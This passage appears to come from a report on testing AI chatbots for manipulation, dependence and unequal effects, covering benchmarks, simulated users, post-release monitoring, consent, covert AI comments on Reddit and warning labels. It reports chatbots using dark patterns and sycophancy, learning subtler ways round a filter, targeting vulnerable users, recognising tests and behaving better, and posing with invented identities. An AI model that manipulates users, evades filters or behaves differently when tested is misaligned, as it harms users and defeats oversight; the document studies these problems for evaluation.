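An AI mediator can also try to help a minority directly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 people in South Korea into groups of four. They randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior, and designed the tasks so that the junior preferred a bolder option than the seniors did. One task was to choose a contractor. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, though everyone received the same pay in the end.

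Some discussions had no AI. In others, an AI regularly posted its own arguments against the majority view. In a third group, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinion. Because the AI also posted its own arguments, the seniors couldn't tell which of its messages came from the junior. The table shows the juniors' averages, with ratings on seven-point scales.

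| Measure | No AI | AI argues | AI argues and relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors who could speak through the AI typed about 23% more than juniors without AI, but they didn't send more messages, and the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is stronger evidence that these juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors' ratings hardly changed.

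Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who had hoped for more recognition watched the group dismiss the relayed opinion. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that hiding who held the opinion protected juniors from retaliation but also took away their chance to be heard. The AI's own arguments did better, perhaps because juniors felt less alone in disagreeing and had nothing personal at stake when seniors ignored those arguments.

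Neither version changed the balance of power, and groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. The seniors were indifferent, whereas in another experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% versus 65%). But those participants were answering factual questions and had no rank to defend.

With only 24 juniors, the averages in the table are imprecise. The participants were also playing roles for an afternoon, and an employee whose boss can punish dissent might value anonymity more than they did.

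### Whether categories such as age are too crude

Lee and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so the juniors fared worse because of their position in the group, not who they were. The same person could be the junior at work and the dominant voice at home. This supports the objection to many group comparisons that categories such as age are crude stand-ins for what makes a particular person vulnerable.

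The example of the chatbot that helps 90% of users and harms 10% shows how much a crude category can miss. Suppose half the users are under 40, and the people it harms make up 15% of the under-40s and 5% of the rest. The average change is then

0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 7 = 1.5 points for the under-40s, and

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 7 = 2.5 points for the over-40s.

Both age groups appear to benefit on average. The gap between them is 1 point, half the average effect, so a trial would need 16 times as many people to detect it as to detect the average effect. The gap between vulnerable users and everyone else is 10 points, which researchers could detect without enlarging the trial if they could identify those users directly. Banning the under-40s would protect three quarters of the vulnerable users, but it would also exclude the 85% of under-40s who benefit.

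Who counts as a minority can depend on how researchers define the term. In the benchmark of 18 models, the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. These overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of people who said they were in the minority. One person who was unsure about tariffs felt out of step with the country, though many others had written much the same. Another made the rare argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel unusual. The models represented both kinds of minority less well, but fixing the problem for one might not fix it for the other.

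The objection is much weaker when the system itself treats a group differently. Rufus failed on questions that left out "is", regardless of the asker's personality, so comparing dialects is the right way to find that fault.

Measures of individual vulnerability are also not yet good enough to replace age. Need for cognition changed the chatbot's success rate by only about 4 points per standard deviation. An app can also check a birth date more easily than give every user a personality test. A company that could identify vulnerable users could also exploit them, as the chatbot did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Removing a harmful tactic for everyone avoids that risk, because the company doesn't have to work out who is vulnerable.

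## How AI systems are tested for manipulation and dependence

Before releasing a new chatbot, developers want to know whether it manipulates people or makes them dependent. Their cheapest tests involve no people and measure only what the chatbot writes. Developers have to pay volunteers to find out how its writing affects people, and they usually can't measure the effects over many months until the public is already using it.

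### Fixed prompts and an LLM judge

The simplest method is to send a model a fixed list of prompts and have an LLM judge score each reply. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses 660 prompts to test for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own interests. For example, a prompt might ask the chatbot to be the user's friend, and the judge would check whether the reply claims a friendship that a program can't offer. DarkBench tested 14 models and found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average. Its prompts were written to bring out this behaviour, so 48% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users see it.

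OpenAI first tested for dependence in the same way. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a set of difficult conversations and measured the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507, and the updated version released on 3 October scored 0.976. The test, called "emotional reliance", measures the chatbot's replies, so it can't show whether any user became dependent.

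The improvement also looks larger than it would in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, so some of the gain is probably real.

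Its results on delusions and mania suggest that the measured improvement depends heavily on the test method. On the automated test, the same update cut the share of bad replies from 72.7% to 7.4%, a fall of 90%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates a 65% fall in real mental health conversations. Experts found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These figures don't contradict one another, because they cover different conversations and the last has a different baseline, but the first alone would lead a reader to expect too much improvement.

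### Simulated users

A fixed prompt stays the same whatever the chatbot says, so some newer benchmarks use longer exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues mention OpenDeception, which simulates conversations between AI agents, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses to help with unethical persuasion and whether outside pressure changes its answer.

OpenAI now has a language model play a difficult user whose messages depend on the chatbot's replies. A simulated user might say that nobody else understands her, then press harder if the chatbot suggests calling a friend. Graders check every reply in the conversation, whereas the earlier tests covered only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores for emotional reliance:

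| Model | Share of replies within the rules | Failures per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.857 | 143 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.953 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 47 |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.5 failed almost six times as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol failed less often than GPT-5.5, but still more often than GPT-5.4.

A score per reply also makes failures look rarer than a score per conversation would. If 4.7% of replies fail and the failures are independent, a conversation with ten replies has a 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that chance. OpenAI warns that the test cases are deliberately hard and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

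In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new version scored 0.961 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced. That is an increase from 11 to 39 failures per 1,000 replies, but OpenAI did not count the difference as statistically significant. If OpenAI used the usual 5% level, the test had roughly the statistical power of fewer than 240 independent replies per model, so it could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

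The new version scored significantly worse on self-harm, at 0.901 compared with 0.967 for the previous version. Yet when OpenAI tried it on real users before the full release, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company says it will investigate why the results differ. The simulated users may be unrealistic, or the new version may be worse only with the most troubled users, who are too few to change an average across everyone.

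The August results also included OpenAI's first published tests for users under 18, who get stricter rules. For instance, ChatGPT must not engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance under these rules, and the model it replaced scored 0.937, again not a significant difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance for both adults and under-18s. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their predecessors in the simulated conversations. OpenAI now runs these tests routinely, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes both the simulated-user and under-18 tests.

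### How Anthropic tests for sycophancy

Anthropic uses a similar method to test whether Claude flatters users or encourages their delusions. One Claude model, the auditor, acts out a worrying situation over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model then grades the transcript, and people check some of the grades. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both problems (lower is better). It has also released a version of the tool, called Petri, that anyone can use to test any company's model.

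A second test gave much worse results. Anthropic took real conversations with older models, which users had shared as feedback, and asked newer models to continue them from the middle. This is harder because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In conversations where the older model may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic did not limit the test to those in which the older model had definitely been sycophantic.

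Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off with warmth. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did very well in new conversations but badly when it took over one that had already drifted. People who return every evening to the same long conversation about their marriage are closer to the second situation.

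Results also depend on the subject of the test. When Anthropic used real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The gap was much smaller on the easiest test, single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, where the models scored 98.6% and 97.2%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model's results on user wellbeing as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. The mental health tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. A chatbot could handle all of these well and still leave a lonely user wanting it more while enjoying it less. The card also reports a test of whether Claude could run a political influence campaign by itself. A version without safety training fell well short of being able to do so, and the finished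 model refused.

### Replaying real conversations

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so OpenAI also tests new models on past conversations. It takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data, deletes the last reply in each and has the new model write another. An automated grader then looks for replies that break the rules. Because the sample resembles ordinary use, OpenAI can use the result to forecast how often the model will break the rules after release.

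For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. To check its forecasting method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself. The simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare problems.

Replaying old conversations with a new model is a good way to estimate how often it writes a bad reply. Replay works less well for dependence, because the new model writes only one reply and an older model has written the rest. If the new model gradually became more affectionate over a month, a replay would show at most one affectionate sentence.

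### Trials with people and Google DeepMind's threshold

Akbulut and colleagues point out that benchmarks can't show whether manipulation works, because they leave out people, and an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view or behaviour. Testing with people is far more expensive than running a benchmark, since their nine studies needed 10,101 participants and supervision by an ethics committee.

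Google DeepMind has tied such trials to decisions about releasing models. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities to look for and how to respond to them. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it. Akbulut and colleagues explain the method behind that assessment and extend it to more subjects and countries.

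It is hard to tell from the trial results whether the model has reached the threshold. On policy questions, Gemini's success rate with people who initially disagreed was 15 to 18 percentage points higher than the one-sided flip cards'. Whether that is "substantial" is a matter of judgement, and researchers cannot deliberately cause severe harm in a trial to test whether the model can cause it.

The threshold also leaves out much of the harm that matters in social dialogue. It covers large-scale misuse, such as a campaign to mislead voters. An AI companion that makes each user feel slightly guilty for leaving may never cause harm severe enough to count. The threshold also doesn't address dependence, which is a separate problem.

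OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which serves the same purpose as Google's policy. Persuasion had been one of four risks in the original version, and a high enough rating could have held back a release. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In August 2026, it rated GPT-5.6 Sol on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

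This decision is defensible because OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harm, and most of the persuasion researchers have measured wears off within months. But a ban on campaigning restricts customers and doesn't stop a model from swaying people who ask it for advice. The emotional reliance tests are also outside the framework, so a bad score on them doesn't trigger the safeguards that a bad score on cybersecurity would.

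### Monitoring after release

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can scan conversations for signs of harm. This covers far more people than any trial, but real cases are so rare that most of the flagged conversations may be false alarms, as with OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users:

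- 150 are dependent, and the detector flags 135 of them.
- 99,850 are not, and the detector flags about 999 of them.

The detector flags 1,134 people, and only 135 of them (12%) are dependent. With 1.2 billion users, it would flag about 13.6 million people, of whom 12 million would be false alarms.

The company could still estimate the true rate if it knew exactly how often the detector makes mistakes:

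true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Here the formula gives (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%. But if the false alarm rate were really 1.1%, it would give 0.04%. To avoid this error, the company would need people to check a very large random sample of conversations from users the detector had cleared or flagged.

Trends are also hard to detect. If a new model doubled the number of dependent users, the share flagged would rise only from 1.13% to 1.27%, which a company might attribute to seasonal variation.

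Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Anthropic scans conversations on its website for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. A false alarm irritates the user for a moment, so the company can accept many of them. Locking someone out of an AI companion they have talked to for a year would require much better evidence.

The company could get better evidence by waiting until it has flagged a user in two separate weeks before acting. If the detector's mistakes in one week were unrelated to its mistakes in the other, it would flag about 122 dependent users and 10 others in both weeks, and it would be right about 92% of them. In practice, the same mistakes would often recur. For example, a novelist who uses the chatbot to write love letters between her characters could set off the detector every week.

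Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies respond when signs of overreliance recur and build up, starting with gentler steps. In the donated conversations with AI companions that they studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained a sign of overreliance, and a single sign meant little. They also tested whether open-source language models could find the signs, and at least one set-up did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. Some of those behaviours came from only a few users, so the models might do worse on new people. The researchers could run these models on their own computers, so no private chats went to an outside company.

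### Reasons to distrust a good score

Several of these tests count how often a model writes something objectionable. Trials by Akbulut and colleagues showed that such counts are a poor guide to how much a model sways people. A developer that relied on them could therefore approve a model that uses subtler tactics but persuades just as well.

LLM judges add their own errors, which matter most when scores are high. If a model scores 0.98, some of the remaining 0.02 may be good replies that the judge misread, and some bad replies may have passed. Training against a particular judge can make this worse, because the model may learn to satisfy the judge. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned subtler ways round a filter. OpenAI credits its simulated users with helping to improve its models, which is a sensible use of a test but may carry the same risk.

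Most tests are also too short to detect dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, wanting and liking diverged only over several weeks, so a one-hour test would have missed the change.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI found mentions of a possible test in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 8.83% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% of the original, real tasks. For GPT-6 Sol, the figure was 4.76%. When OpenAI left out every task with such reasoning, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious problems than its predecessor. However, a model could recognise a test without writing it down, and a lonely user played by a language model may be easier or harder to recognise than a simulated coding task.

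Outsiders have few ways to check the results. Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 tests itself. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-5.6 for problems such as hiding its abilities, but OpenAI produced the emotional reliance scores. The company writes the rules, chooses the conversations and builds the graders. It changes them over time and warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, so a rise from one card to the next could reflect an easier test. Outsiders can check for sycophancy and manipulation using Petri and the study materials that Akbulut and colleagues have published.

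Finally, developers publish few results by group. For dependence, the main exception is OpenAI's scores for under-18s, which measure how a model treats someone it believes to be a teenager, not how teenagers respond.

### A test plan for all three harms

No developer has published a plan that covers manipulation, dependence and unequal effects together, but researchers have proposed most of the parts. Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring cues and their effects separately, in the settings and countries where people will use the model. Nguyen and colleagues want tests to follow patterns across whole conversations. Kirk and colleagues measure dependence by comparing how much people want to use the AI with how much they like using it. The table combines these proposals with methods from the experiments on dialect, group discussion and simulated feedback.

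| Harm | For every new version | In trials with people | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Count cues in simulated conversations about personal decisions, including attempts to leave | Compare changes in belief and behaviour with those after one-sided reading | Replay real conversations and check a random sample by hand |
| Dependence | Score relationship-seeking and sycophancy, in new conversations and ones already under way | Track wanting and liking for at least four weeks, then follow up after access ends | Look for signs that recur over weeks, and ask users about sleep, work and friends |
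| Unequal effects | Send the same requests in several languages and dialects, from users with and without signs of vulnerability | Recruit enough people from each group to compare the effects | Publish error rates and outcomes by group where users agree to share the information |

Comparing vulnerable users with ordinary users matters because an average over both groups can hide the targeting of vulnerable users, as it did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. A tester could check for targeting by changing only one detail, such as whether the user mentions having no friends, and seeing whether the advice gets worse.

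Trials of AI mediators and writing assistants should compare people who use the system with similar people who don't, and measure their decisions and opinions as well as their satisfaction.

Developers should also decide before the test what result would delay a release. Otherwise they can explain away a bad score. OpenAI's August results gave a score of 0.961 for emotional reliance, but with no published limit, readers can't tell whether that was a pass. Developers should let an outside body withhold some of the test conversations from them, so that they can't train on those conversations.

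The long trials are the hardest part of testing to fit between model releases. OpenAI published system cards for new or updated models on 9 July, 6 August, 3 September, 7 October and 26 October 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A four-week trial of each version would often finish after the next version had come out.

Developers could instead run long trials on behaviours that many versions of a model share. Kirk and colleagues made this possible for relationship-seeking by scoring other models on the scale from their month-long trial. With results like theirs, a developer could score a new version in a day and estimate how much dependence to expect. The estimate would be accurate only if people responded to the new model as they did to the old one, so the developer would have to repeat the long trial from time to time.

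## Consent, disclosure and warnings as protection

Tests estimate how a chatbot affects people in general. Companies could also tell each user what the chatbot does and let them decide whether to accept it. Consent can make some kinds of influence fair, just as a patient's consent can make an operation fair, and a warning might weaken the influence.

### What informed consent requires

Informed consent means that a person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees freely and can withdraw later. A surgeon can usually meet these conditions by describing the operation beforehand, but all four are harder to meet with a chatbot that adapts to its user.

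The developer can't say what the chatbot will tell a particular user in six months, because that depends on what the user says and which model the company is running by then, but it can describe general tendencies. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. A companion app could print such a figure on its sign-up page, which would be more informative than a notice that the character "may express emotions".

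But a new user can understand the figure and still assume she is in the other 77%. This confidence is probably common, since most people who received biased autocomplete suggestions denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Consent to keep using a companion chatbot may not be fully voluntary, because the chatbot can influence that decision. Nobody forces a man to renew his subscription after six months, but by then the companion has helped shape the preferences behind his choice. If it sends messages begging him to stay while he is closing his account, it also pressures him directly.

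A user can easily withdraw consent by deleting the app, but this doesn't restore their earlier opinions, and it may hurt. Replika users grieved when an update changed their companions, so leaving probably gets harder as the bond grows.

### Unnoticed influence, later bonds and other people

People can consent to some influence that they can't notice. Patients in a drug trial agree to receive either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. Similarly, a smoker could ask a chatbot to steer him away from cigarettes without telling him how. He wouldn't notice the individual nudges, but he would have chosen their aim and could read the chatbot's instructions afterwards.

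Consent to influence seems valid if the person knows its purpose and limits and can find out later what happened. The phrase "may try to persuade you" in a chatbot's terms of service is too vague. A woman who accepts it might expect adverts for running shoes, but she has not agreed to let the chatbot take sides in her marriage.

Consent at sign-up can't cover a bond that forms later. The company that runs a companion app could ask users for consent again after a month and show them how many hours they have spent on the app. It should ask on a plain screen, not in the companion's voice. By then users may say yes because they are attached, so it would also help to let them set a daily limit at sign-up.

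In a mediated discussion, one person's consent doesn't cover the others. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of accepting an AI mediator, independently of the rest. All five members of a small group would accept it 59% of the time, but all 50 members of a citizens' assembly would do so only about 0.5% of the time. Large groups therefore have to vote, and the result binds people who voted against the mediator. Organisers could at least let those people submit comments that the AI doesn't reword.

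Consent can't protect those who are affected but have no say, such as the charity that received less money when an AI facilitator joined the discussion, or the sister whose quarrel a user describes to ChatGPT. They depend instead on the system behaving well.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw to test whether moods spread between friends. Its News Feed already showed only a selection of friends' posts. For some users, software also left out some posts containing a positive word, and for others, some containing a negative word. The chance of leaving out each such post was between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For control groups, it left out a similar proportion of posts at random.

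People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest change was a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words, or about one fewer positive word in every 25 posts of average length (about 40 words).

Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. They wrote that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell's ethics board had decided the experiment was outside its remit because Facebook conducted it for internal purposes. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outcry focused on the lack of consent beyond the standard terms and the lack of meaningful outside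 ethics review.

*Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes Kramer's reply that the team never meant to upset anyone and that the effect was barely detectable. He conceded that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused, and said that Facebook had improved its internal reviews since 2012. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* reports that the psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the study by arguing that online platforms make similar nudges all the time without users' knowledge.

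The journal published a formal expression of concern about the paper but did not retract it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that US rules on human research did not bind Facebook because it was a private company. He was still concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

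Users who accepted a general data policy did not give informed consent, because they didn't know about the experiment and so couldn't refuse or leave it. The tiny effect is a better defence against the charge of harm, though an average could hide a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed. Yarkoni's point suggests that ordinary product tests also lack informed consent, but that doesn't excuse this experiment. Companies also have a bad incentive, because they can avoid such criticism by not publishing their results.

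### Covert AI comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post comments there. The forum bans AI comments, and neither its members nor its moderators knew about the experiment.

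*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, an LLM judge ranked them, and the top-ranked reply appeared after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes that model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

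Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). References to other people's identities appeared in 46% of the comments, but that figure includes passing mentions of groups such as teenagers, so it overstates how often the AI targeted someone personally.

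iAfrica reports the draft finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how many earned a delta. It is unclear how much of this success came from good arguments and how much from invented life stories.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The researchers defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

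A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum.

The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, but the researchers then decided not to publish them. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The ethics committee said that it would review studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

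Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university said it was not responsible for the experiment because the lead researcher had left before it began. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

The researchers' strongest defence is that people on a forum argue as they normally would, whereas paid participants know they are being studied. But the researchers could have approached the moderators, who had helped with earlier studies, or recruited members willing to take part in an undisclosed experiment at some point in the following months. This would have made the study somewhat less realistic but preserved consent.

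Individual consent would still not have covered the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would now trust that they were talking to people. Someone who never encountered one of the bots may stop taking a stranger's story seriously.

### Deceiving participants to measure manipulation

Researchers who measure manipulation face a dilemma, because telling participants about it changes the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that moved people's views on a policy by 12.6 points out of 100. When participants first read the chatbot's instructions, it moved their views by 6.3 points. A developer who disclosed everything to participants might therefore judge a chatbot safe after measuring half its usual effect.

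Researchers usually compromise by telling participants part of the truth, having an ethics committee approve the plan and explaining the rest in a debriefing. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent from everyone but did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, and set up instant alerts so the team could respond to unsafe conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to the procedure and learned only at the end that the chatbot had a hidden incentive.

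Unlike the Reddit users, these people knew they were in a study. But they couldn't weigh the risk of a tactic nobody had described to them, so such deception is defensible only when little is at stake. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low and debriefed their participants with a video and a compulsory quiz.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debriefing can undo the effect of a misleading AI conversation. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. These participants then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points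 below its starting level.

The result from Costello and colleagues is encouraging, but they measured belief immediately after the correction. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the old belief could return. Participants who quit early also miss a debriefing at the end, so researchers should send it to them separately.

Debriefing is less suited to studies of dependence. It can correct a false claim about aircraft trails, but telling a lonely man that his companion's affection was an experimental condition might hurt him more.

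### Whether telling people helps

Regulators often want companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Such disclosure has little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

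Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversations with 1,500 UK adults. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The label gave them no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group, including those without a label, realised they were talking to an AI. But this can't fully explain the finding, because 39% of people who read an unlabelled message in the study by Gallegos and colleagues thought a human had written it.

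Telling people the chatbot's purpose worked better. A third group in the UK experiment saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. They argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier.

A general warning can also help protect people against AI political persuasion. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political subject with a chatbot. Some were first told that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable further effect.

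DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photo of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

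*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested the most detailed warnings. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the interface named manipulative tactics as they appeared, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. In earlier interviews, people had ignored a long, running list of tactics but liked short tags under each message. One said the tags explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me".

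Warnings about flattery were less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot that took their side in a real quarrel. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with an added statement that this can damage relationships.

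| Study | What people learned | What the AI was doing | Reduction in its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Supporting a policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | Supporting a policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its goal and instructions | Supporting a policy | About 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be told to persuade | Mostly opposing the user's view | 48% |
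| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT favours the other party | Correcting the user's mistake | 28% |
| Smith and colleagues | Its tactics and possible motives | Giving advice with a hidden goal | 78% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may agree when you are wrong | Taking the user's side | None detected |

The percentages depend on how persuasive each chatbot was to begin with. The 48% reduction amounted to only two or three points on a 100-point scale, and in the second experiment the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. These results don't show whether a warning still works after someone has seen it many times.

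### Why warnings work for some kinds of influence

The banners about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot but didn't significantly change how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, such as a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in feeling in the right.

One reason for the difference may be that some warnings are harder to heed than others. Someone whose chatbot disputes her politics can heed the warning by keeping the opinion she already has, but if it says she was right to shout at her sister, she has to give up a comforting conclusion. This explanation is incomplete, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked less well on people who already favoured the policy. But people probably find it less painful to be wrong about a policy than about how they treated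 a sister.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. They also point to the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

The failed warnings about autocomplete need a different explanation, because those suggestions could favour a side that the writer opposed. People warned about a chatbot can argue with it, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, those who read the strongest message about bias wrote more and argued more. People writing an essay with autocomplete are busy with their own text and have no opponent to answer.

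No experiment has yet given people the same warning about the same subject in both settings, so differences in wording or topic could also be responsible. For writing assistants, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more promising remedy, which is for developers to monitor and control the opinions built into the model. This doesn't rely on the writer to notice anything.

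### The cost of general distrust

A warning can also make people reject good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful, and it argued for the consensus among economists. Of the people who got no warning, 34% fully abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning.

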